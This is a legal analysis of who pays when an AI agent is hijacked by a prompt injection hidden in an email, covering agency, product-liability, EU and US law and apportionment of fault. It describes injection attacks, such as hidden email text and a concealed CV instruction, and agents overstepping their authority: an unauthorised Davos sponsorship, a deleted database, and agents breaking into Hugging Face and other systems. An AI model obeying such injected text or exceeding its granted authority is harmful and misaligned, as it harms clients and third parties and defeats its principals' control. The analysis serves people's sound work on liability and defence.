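In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and under their control. FKKS explains that this relationship requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts may still borrow rules made for human agents and employees.

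| Doctrine | Rule for people | The $100,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal has expressly or impliedly allowed the act | Disputed: the settings allowed any recipient, but the service wanted only genuine bills paid |
| Apparent authority | The principal's conduct gives an outsider reason to believe that the agent may act | The bank might rely on this, but the attacker could not |
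| Ratification | The principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act | Unlikely, because the service gained nothing |
| Employer's liability | An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work | Depends on whether the hijacked agent was still doing its job |

FKKS suggests that permission settings can be evidence of express authority. On that view, almost everything a hijacked agent does would be authorised, because the agent can act only where its permissions allow. The agent's instructions and purpose are probably better evidence of what the service intended it to do, since the settings show only what it could do.

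Yao describes a case in which an agent exceeded its authority with no attacker involved. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to seek access to the event but not to buy a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

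An employer is usually not liable for a "frolic", the legal term for an employee abandoning the job for some purpose of their own. Yao applies this idea to agents that drift from their task without checking with the user. The idea fits a hijacked agent poorly, because the agent was handling invoices as the service had asked and had no purpose of its own. It is more like a clerk who falls for a forged invoice than one who steals, since the deceived clerk is still doing the employer's work.

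If a court accepted that comparison, the service could be liable even if its managers had been careful. But an employer is liable only for an employee's *wrongful* act, and courts have no settled test for carelessness by software. A human clerk would not have seen the hidden instruction and so could not have followed it. The client could argue that the agent therefore did worse than a careful clerk, but the service could reply that this difference makes the comparison with a clerk useless.

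Vendors can also face claims under these rules. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplied AI tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. According to another page on its website, the airline did not give the discount after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

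Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

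The tribunal that decided *Moffatt* handles small claims, and its decision does not bind other courts. The case also did not involve a hijacked chatbot. If an injected instruction made a bank's assistant deliver a phishing message and a customer lost money as a result, the customer could cite *Moffatt* against the argument that the assistant was responsible for its own words. The bank could answer that it had taken reasonable care and that the false information came from a criminal, and *Moffatt* does not settle either point.

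### The Federal Trade Commission

Regulators can also act against a deployer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that AI agents are independent actors. If someone gives a tool an instruction and the tool carries it out, Ferguson said, "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes the remark and reports that Ferguson thought it too early for new laws.

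Ferguson also said that when companies had described AI systems as escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had been following instructions. Ferguson's account does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody at OpenAI had ordered. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had.

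A hijacked agent raises another difficulty because the attacker gave the harmful instruction. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) argues that Ferguson's reasoning often leads to the deployer's staff, who give agents their tasks. In the accounting case, however, the staff asked only for genuine bills to be paid, so the argument against the service depends on the access it granted.

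Ferguson's remarks are not law, and Brinsa reads his earlier decisions as requiring more than a capable product that someone misuses. But the FTC has acted against victims of hacking before. In the Wyndham case, hackers stole payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers, and the FTC accused the hotel company of unreasonably weak security. The appeals court let the case proceed, holding that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when its conduct was not the most immediate cause.

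*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act without instructions. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The bill might not cover a hijacked agent that only sent a wrong payment.

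### European duties

If the hijacked agent had emailed a client's payroll records to the attacker, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of precautions, and the likelihood and severity of harm. These factors resemble Hand's. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

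People can claim compensation under the GDPR, and the burden of proof favours them more than in an ordinary negligence case. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a cyberattack against Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed data on millions of people. The court held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. To escape liability for damage caused by criminals, the controller must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that led to the damage.

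The EU AI Act places further duties on deployers of high-risk systems. Hennis summarises two from Article 26. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and they must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would apply to an agent used for hiring but not to the accounting service's agent. A job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's agent to rank that applicant first. From December 2027, an employer with nobody competent to question the ranking could be in breach of the Act. The Act itself does not entitle a rejected applicant to damages, though a court might treat the breach as evidence of carelessness.

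### The deployer's best reply

The service can fairly say that it only rents the model and could not inspect or repair it. This is a strong reply if the client complains that the service used a model with a weakness, but the service would still need to show that it had chosen and tested the product sensibly, perhaps by reading the developer's published injection results and trying some attacks on its own set-up. The reply would also be strong if the developer had weakened the model in an unannounced update, or if the service had required an employee to approve new recipients and a compromised connector had shown that employee false details.

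But the service could have prevented this payment without repairing the model. It chose to let the agent send $100,000 to a new recipient without asking anyone, and it did not need the developer's help to change that setting. Similarly, an employer cannot remove every weakness in an employee's judgement, but it can decide who may sign large cheques.

Some deployers have less real control over permissions than the service had. PocketOS, for example, had not realised how much access its Railway token gave. A deployer in that position can argue that it took reasonable care with the information it had, and that the supplier should answer for any confusing design.

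## What the developer and the tool supplier answer for

The client could also sue the developer whose model followed the hidden instruction, or the supplier of the email connector. It has no contract with either, so it would have to sue in tort, for example in negligence or product liability. Product liability lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective product even if they bought nothing from that maker.

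### Design defects in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A model that follows hidden instructions usually does so in every copy, so the client would allege a design defect.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Many states use this test or a similar one, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either approach. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there who shows that the design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's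 benefits outweigh its risks.

An alternative design only has to reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. A new car without seat belts would be defective, even though seat belts do not save every passenger. If the developer argues that no alternative exists because no known model resists every injection, the client could still propose several.

| Alternative design | Evidence that it would help | The developer's likely answer |
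|---|---|---|
| Supply the model with added safeguards switched on | In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut successful attacks from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% | The service built its own harness and could have added filters |
| Use a more resistant model | In the invented reruns, wrong payments fell from 16 in 20 to 2 | That model did not exist at the time |
| Fix the plan before the agent reads any email, as CaMeL does | It would block payments that nobody had requested | The agent would be less useful, and false account numbers could still get through |
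| Require approval for new recipients by default | An employee could stop the payment | The service controls its own permissions |

Courts normally compare a product's design with alternatives that were feasible when the maker sold it. A hosted model has no single date of sale, because the developer can replace it on its own servers at any time. A court would have to decide whether the relevant version is the one the service first signed up for or the one that made the payment.

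The client's case would be strongest against a developer that sold a complete payment agent and left out safeguards it already had, but in the accounting case the developer supplied only the model. Under the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. The client would argue that the weakness is in the model, while the developer would argue that a model that sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's text is safe enough until someone connects it to a bank account.

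### What a warning achieves

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to give a reasonable warning. Developers often publish the results of injection tests, but the client never read them and could not have changed the agent's settings. Courts often allow a supplier to warn a knowledgeable business customer instead of everyone the product might affect. If the developer had clearly warned the service, the client's failure-to-warn claim against the developer would probably not succeed. The client's negligence claim against the service would be stronger, because the service would have known about the danger.

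A useful warning would tell the service that the agent may follow instructions in an incoming email and should not pay new recipients without approval. A notice that AI can make mistakes would achieve little, because it gives the service nothing to act on. If the developer gave no useful warning, the client would still have to show that one would have changed what the service did. Some states presume that people heed warnings, but the developer could try to rebut this by showing that the service had ignored the same advice from public authorities.

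According to the Restatement's commentary, a maker that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than only warn about the danger.

### Whether an AI service is a product

All of this assumes that the model is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them similarly, but it excludes services. A model that customers reach over the internet is not tangible, and the developer keeps running it, much as a service provider would. But the developer also supplies the same model to many customers, so it can test the model once for all of them and spread the cost of accidents through its prices. Both are common arguments for holding manufacturers strictly liable.

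In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The judge let product-liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

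The accounting client's complaint is on the design side of that line because it concerns the model treating a stranger's email as an order and calling a payment tool, rather than any opinion or advice the model gave. Still, one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

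### The rule on purely financial loss

Even if the model is a defective product, the client may recover nothing from the developer. Product liability covers injuries and damage to property other than the product, but generally not purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a business must rely on its contract when a product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule.

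Judges give two main reasons for it. Businesses can bargain over financial risks in advance and insure against them. One careless act can also cause financial losses for a very long chain of people, whereas physical damage usually has a more limited reach.

The client lost $100,000, but nothing was physically damaged, so a court would probably treat the loss as purely financial. That would defeat a strict-liability claim, however bad the model's design was.

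The rule varies more between states in negligence, as two cases about stolen payment card data show. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), hackers broke into a card payment processor, and the banks that issued the cards had to replace the cards and refund fraudulent charges. The Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, let the banks' negligence claim proceed because they were an identifiable group whose losses the processor could foresee. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit applied Illinois and Missouri law and rejected similar claims against a hacked grocery chain. It left the banks with the remedies available under the network of contracts that governs card payments.

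The client has a much weaker claim against the developer than against the accounting service, with which it has a contract. The client would argue that people whose bills an agent pays are an identifiable group, as the banks were in Heartland. But Heartland handled the banks' own card data, while the developer sells a general-purpose model and may not know that the service has clients.

The rule usually does not block fraud claims, and it has exceptions for some careless misstatements. If the developer had falsely advertised the model as immune to injection and the service had relied on that statement, the service could perhaps sue over it. The rule also would not apply if the hijacked agent had injured someone, for example by changing a patient's medication. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

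### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (EU 2024/2853) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. If an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats it as a new product from that moment.

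A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning, how other connected products may affect it, and any cybersecurity rules that bear on safety. A cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, although one would be useful evidence. The availability of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, and listing warnings does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe.

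A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete resistance to injection when public authorities have warned that such resistance may be impossible. A court might accept this argument for a rare, sophisticated attack but reject it for a crude one that competing products block.

The developer could not rely on the "development risk" defence, which protects a maker if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge of the time. Researchers have known about prompt injection for years, and the defence does not cover a known weakness just because no one can fully repair it.

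### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to compile new documents and present technical evidence in an understandable form. In an injection case, a claimant might ask for the traces, the exact model version and the developer's test results. The maker can seek evidence from the claimant on similar terms.

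Courts must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include a legal duty to build in logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

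The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, if a claimant blames the model's vulnerability to injection, the developer could answer with a removal test showing that the harm occurs just as often without the hostile text. The same result might help the claimant prove a different defect.

### Components, updates and open-source software

An agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and several suppliers' connectors. If a defective component makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from the maker of either the agent or the component, provided the agent's maker installed the component or authorised someone else to do so. Recommending a brand or making a connection technically possible does not count as authorisation. Listing a connector in the developer's own directory of vetted tools goes further, but courts will have to decide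 whether it amounts to authorisation.

The component's maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. A supplier whose connector accurately delivered a hostile email could argue that the agent's maker should not have designed the agent so that an email could trigger a payment.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that builds its own agent on another company's model might therefore be the manufacturer of the agent, while the model's developer remains the manufacturer of the model. By contrast, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, concludes that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer.

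Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within their control. A developer would therefore remain liable if an update made its model easier to hijack. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates.

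Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A volunteer who shares a connector on a public site would normally be exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for the connector's defects.

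### When an attacker exploits the defect

Under the directive, an attacker's crime does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. The directive gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court applying the directive would still have to decide whether the product was defective and whether the defect helped to cause the damage. An American court would also have to ask whether the crime was an intervening act.

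The same rule covers carelessness by third parties. If a deployer gave an agent excessive permissions, the developer would still owe an injured customer full compensation, though it might later recover part of the money from others. The permissions could still affect whether the model was found defective, because a court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen such a set-up.

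A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, for example by not installing an available security update. The maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability toward that person.

### What the directive does not compensate

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim for their losses, so a company cannot. The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The table applies these limits to invented incidents.

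| What the hijacked agent does | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in a home, and a resident becomes ill | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for any resulting financial loss |
| Deletes photographs that the family can restore free of charge from a backup | Usually none, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a self-employed designer's work files | None, because the data had a professional use |
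| Publishes someone's private messages | None, though the GDPR may provide it |
| Sends someone's savings to a stranger | Probably none, because the loss is purely financial |

Januschewsky notes that the new rules also remove a €500 deduction from claims for property damage. This makes small claims more worthwhile, but it does not help the accounting service's client. The client cannot claim if it is a company, and even if the client is an individual, the directive probably still doesn't cover this kind of loss for the $100,000. Other claims under national law remain available, including those for breach of contract and negligence.

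### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws and seven were at an earlier stage. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

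Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the directive on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4. An injured person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in countries that implement it late may have to rely on the old law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

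The national laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier for claimants to use.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims for any kind of loss. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European company in the client's position therefore has to rely on contract law and ordinary national rules on fault.

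### Malicious, careless and hijacked tool suppliers

Suppose the accounting service's investigator finds that the email connector, not the email, caused the payment. If the supplier deliberately altered the connector to change account numbers, the supplier is the attacker. The client could sue it for fraud, and the financial-loss rule would probably not block the claim. Finding the supplier would be difficult, since it may have published the connector under a false name. In the EU, an individual with a valid product claim can ask a distributor to identify either a responsible company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month can become liable itself.

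A supplier can also be careless without altering anything. For example, the connector could have removed the email's hidden text before passing the email to the agent. The client only has to show that this would have stopped this particular attack, although the supplier could fairly object that the feature is less valuable in general because attackers would switch to visible instructions. A supplier can also be careless in choosing default settings. Railway, for example, gave PocketOS a token with far wider access than PocketOS realised.

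The financial-loss rule would still be a serious obstacle to a negligence claim, though a court may sometimes allow claims beyond breach of contract. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its claims against CrowdStrike, including gross negligence and computer trespass. But Delta was CrowdStrike's customer, whereas the accounting client has no dealings with the connector's supplier.

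The supplier may also be a victim. In September 2025 an attacker used a fake support email to take over the account of a programmer who maintained several very popular JavaScript packages. The attacker published new versions that replaced the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments. A hijacked email connector could similarly replace the payment details on invoices.

In a negligence case, the court would consider how well the supplier protected its publishing account and how quickly it warned users. The theft would probably not excuse a supplier that neglected basic login security, because that security is meant to keep thieves out. A supplier that took good precautions and withdrew the package within hours would have a strong defence.

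Under the EU directive, the supplier cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care, but it could argue that the thief, not the supplier, placed the malicious version on the market. An injured person could answer that the supplier was still able to issue updates, which the directive counts as control over the product, and that a third party's act does not reduce a maker's liability. The directive's text does not clearly settle this. The directive would not apply if the supplier was a volunteer working outside any commercial activity.

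### Lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

The 2026 intrusions have led to lawsuits against OpenAI, but they raise a different problem from the accounting case. No third party hijacked the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI both built and deployed them. The courts will therefore not have to divide responsibility between an attacker, a developer and a deployer.

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint, LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused the access, in violation of California's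 computer-crime law. LASST also relies on the state's ban on arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The ban does not remove the need to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint lists warning signs from the weeks before the intrusion, but these are better evidence that OpenAI was careless than that it knew agents were entering Hugging Face's systems.

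LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss of its own, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that diverted staff time can be enough if the organisation did not spend it on the lawsuit. LASST is asking for court orders against further unauthorised access and is not seeking damages.

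California's attorney general filed a broader suit on November 16. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The nuisance claim lets the state seek to end a danger to the public without proving that a product was defective.

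California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

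California wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the competition law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

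Other states are investigating or have taken related action. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24 to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) stresses that this is an investigation, not a finding. Knowles's *Katherine Robertson* (2026) reports that in mid-September the state was still waiting for some of the material. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

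None of these actions would pay Hugging Face for its losses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST had sued because the company was not taking action. Hugging Face may be able to recover its costs without a product liability claim. California's computer-crime law lets a computer's owner claim compensation for unlawful access, including the cost of checking for damage, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

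## How courts, contracts and insurance divide the loss

Suppose the client sues the accounting service, the developer and the email connector's supplier, and a court finds all three at fault. The rule on purely financial losses might shield the developer and the supplier from liability, but this example includes them to show how a court divides a loss. The amount the client recovers depends partly on each party's share of the fault, and even more on how the court treats the share of an attacker nobody can find. Contracts and insurance may then shift the loss again.

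### Shares of fault and who pays them

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility for the loss, and the court reduces the claimant's award by the claimant's share. Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* bars recovery by a claimant who is more than 50% responsible. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant who is even 1% at fault normally recovers nothing.

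States also differ on how much each defendant must pay. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own percentage of the award, so the injured party bears the risk that one of the wrongdoers cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the injured party may collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. That defendant can usually then seek partial repayment from the others, which is called contribution.

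Many states combine proportionate liability with joint and several liability. In Texas, each defendant normally pays only its own percentage of the damages, but one that is more than 50% responsible is jointly and severally liable. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering.

These rules apply mainly to tort claims. The Texas chapter covers torts and claims under the state's consumer-protection law, so a client who sued the service in Texas for breach of contract might recover the full $100,000 without the court dividing fault.

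### The $100,000 divided

Suppose a jury gives the attacker 50% of the fault, the service 30%, the developer 10%, the connector's supplier 5%, and the client 5% for ignoring an alert from its bank. The shares are invented, and the table assumes all three defendants can pay.

| Rule | Service pays | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
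| Several liability, attacker left out | $60,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Several liability, but the service also pays the attacker's share | $80,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Joint and several liability, attacker counted | Up to $95,000 | Up to $95,000 | Up to $95,000 | $95,000 |

When the court leaves the attacker out, the remaining shares add up to 50%, so each one doubles. The client's share rises from 5% to 10%, which reduces its recovery from $95,000 to $90,000.

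The client recovers far less in the first row than in any other, because nobody pays the attacker's share. The other three rules put most or all of that share on the defendants, which raises the recovery by $45,000 or $50,000. If the court leaves the attacker out and all three defendants can pay, the client would recover $90,000 with or without joint and several liability. Under contributory negligence, which is not in the table, the client's 5% share would reduce the award to zero.

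Counting the attacker's share can also keep a defendant below a legal threshold. In Texas, if the jury counted the attacker, the service would owe only $30,000. Otherwise, the service's share would be 60%, and the client could collect the whole $90,000 from it. The service would then have to recover $20,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the supplier, and would bear whatever either could not pay.

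Contribution raises the same problem among the defendants. Suppose the client collects $95,000 from the developer under joint and several liability. If the other two defendants owe the developer only their original percentages, the developer recovers $35,000 and bears the remaining $60,000. If all three instead divide the attacker's share in proportion to their own shares, the developer's final cost is about $21,100.

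When one party cannot pay, dividing its share among the others in proportion to their own shares is much more common than dividing it equally, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), which the paper cites, two solvent parties had shares of 10% and 40%. A California court divided the unpaid share between them in that proportion, so they bore 20% and 80% of the total.

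### Whether a careless defendant can share blame with a criminal

If the service should have required approval for new recipients in order to stop thieves, it seems odd to reduce its liability because a thief caused the loss. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused such reductions when the defendant had a duty to prevent the crime or could foresee it. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) described this as the majority view among courts that had considered whether to divide fault by percentage between deliberate and careless defendants.

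Other states do compare the fault of a deliberate wrongdoer with that of a careless party. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in *Blazovic v. Andrich* (1991), as did Indiana's in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a case about a business owner's duty to protect a customer from a foreseeable crime. Indiana's statute expressly includes deliberate acts in its definition of fault. A jury there may still give the careless party the larger share, for example if the criminal would have had no opportunity without that party's lapse.

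The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) offers a compromise. Under section 14, the jury assigns the criminal a share of the responsibility, but a defendant that failed to protect the injured party from the specific risk of that crime must pay the criminal's share as well as its own. The third row of the table applies this rule to the service.

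The Indiana court declined to adopt section 14. The state legislature had abolished joint and several liability for most such cases, and the court thought it inconsistent to make a business pay a criminal's share with no right to contribution. A right to contribution would be worth little to the accounting service, because nobody can find the attacker.

A court may also refuse to let a jury assign a share of the fault to an unidentified attacker. In *Field v. The Boyer Co.* (1998), a woman sued the owners of a Utah shopping centre after an unknown man assaulted her there. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the man's conduct but could not assign him a percentage of the fault, so the other shares had to add up to 100%. One judge disagreed with the lead opinion that deliberate and careless fault can be compared. If they could be, he warned, a thief could argue for lower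 damages because the victim had been careless.

The following year, a bill in the Utah Legislature proposed allowing shares of fault for people outside the lawsuit whose identity was "known or unknown". Under Utah's current code, a jury can assign a share of fault to someone outside the lawsuit if a party has filed its basis for blaming that person and any identifying details it can reasonably obtain.

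Texas has a procedure for defendants who blame an unidentified criminal, whom its code calls "Jane Doe" or "John Doe". The defendant must do this within 60 days of filing its first answer to the lawsuit. It must give facts that show a reasonable probability of a crime, along with every identifying characteristic it knows. Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party* describes a 2024 case in which the defendants blamed an unknown person without alleging a crime. An appeals court refused to let them correct the omission after the deadline.

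In a Texas lawsuit, the accounting service would therefore need to investigate quickly. It could offer the hostile email and the receiving account's details as its first evidence of a crime. If the client later asked the court to drop John Doe from the case for lack of evidence, the service could answer with the reruns, in which the agent made almost no wrong payments once the email was removed. The service has a financial reason to find an attacker, and the client has one to argue that the agent would have made the payment anyway.

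A jury may also assign the attacker no fault. In *Georgia CVS Pharmacy LLC v. Carmichael*, an unidentified gunman shot a man in a pharmacy's car park. The jury assigned 95% of the fault to the pharmacy, 5% to the injured man and none to the gunman. Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders* puts the verdict at $45 million.

Georgia's Supreme Court doubted that such a division was logical but upheld it because the trial judge had told the jury to consider everyone whose "negligence" contributed, and the gunman had acted deliberately rather than negligently.

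In April 2025, Georgia changed how fault is divided in lawsuits over poor security on a property. A judge must now order a new trial if the jury does not assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*. Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) describes a presumption that most of the fault belongs to the person who caused the injury. These rules concern property owners and their security contractors, so they would not directly cover a hijacked agent.

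### When jurors blame the AI itself

Jurors may also want to blame the AI, which cannot legally bear any fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 199 American adults recruited online. Each participant read two of four short scenarios about harm involving generative AI and then divided the fault three times:

1. They divided it among the victim, the AI's user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself.
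2. They learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided it again without the AI.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided it once more with a calculator showing the result.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. In one scenario, an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reveals parts of it to strangers. Three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When they had to divide the fault without the AI, one gave its whole share to the company. Another raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but cut the company's to 30%. That change would have cost the author $15,000 of a $100,000 claim.

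In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Some movement is unsurprising, because removing one party and rescaling the rest raises each remaining party's percentage. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or the user still gained blame in 27% of the answers.

The company in these scenarios both developed and deployed the AI, and the user's role is the most similar to the accounting service's. A similar shift in the client's lawsuit could therefore move fault from the developer to the service or the client.

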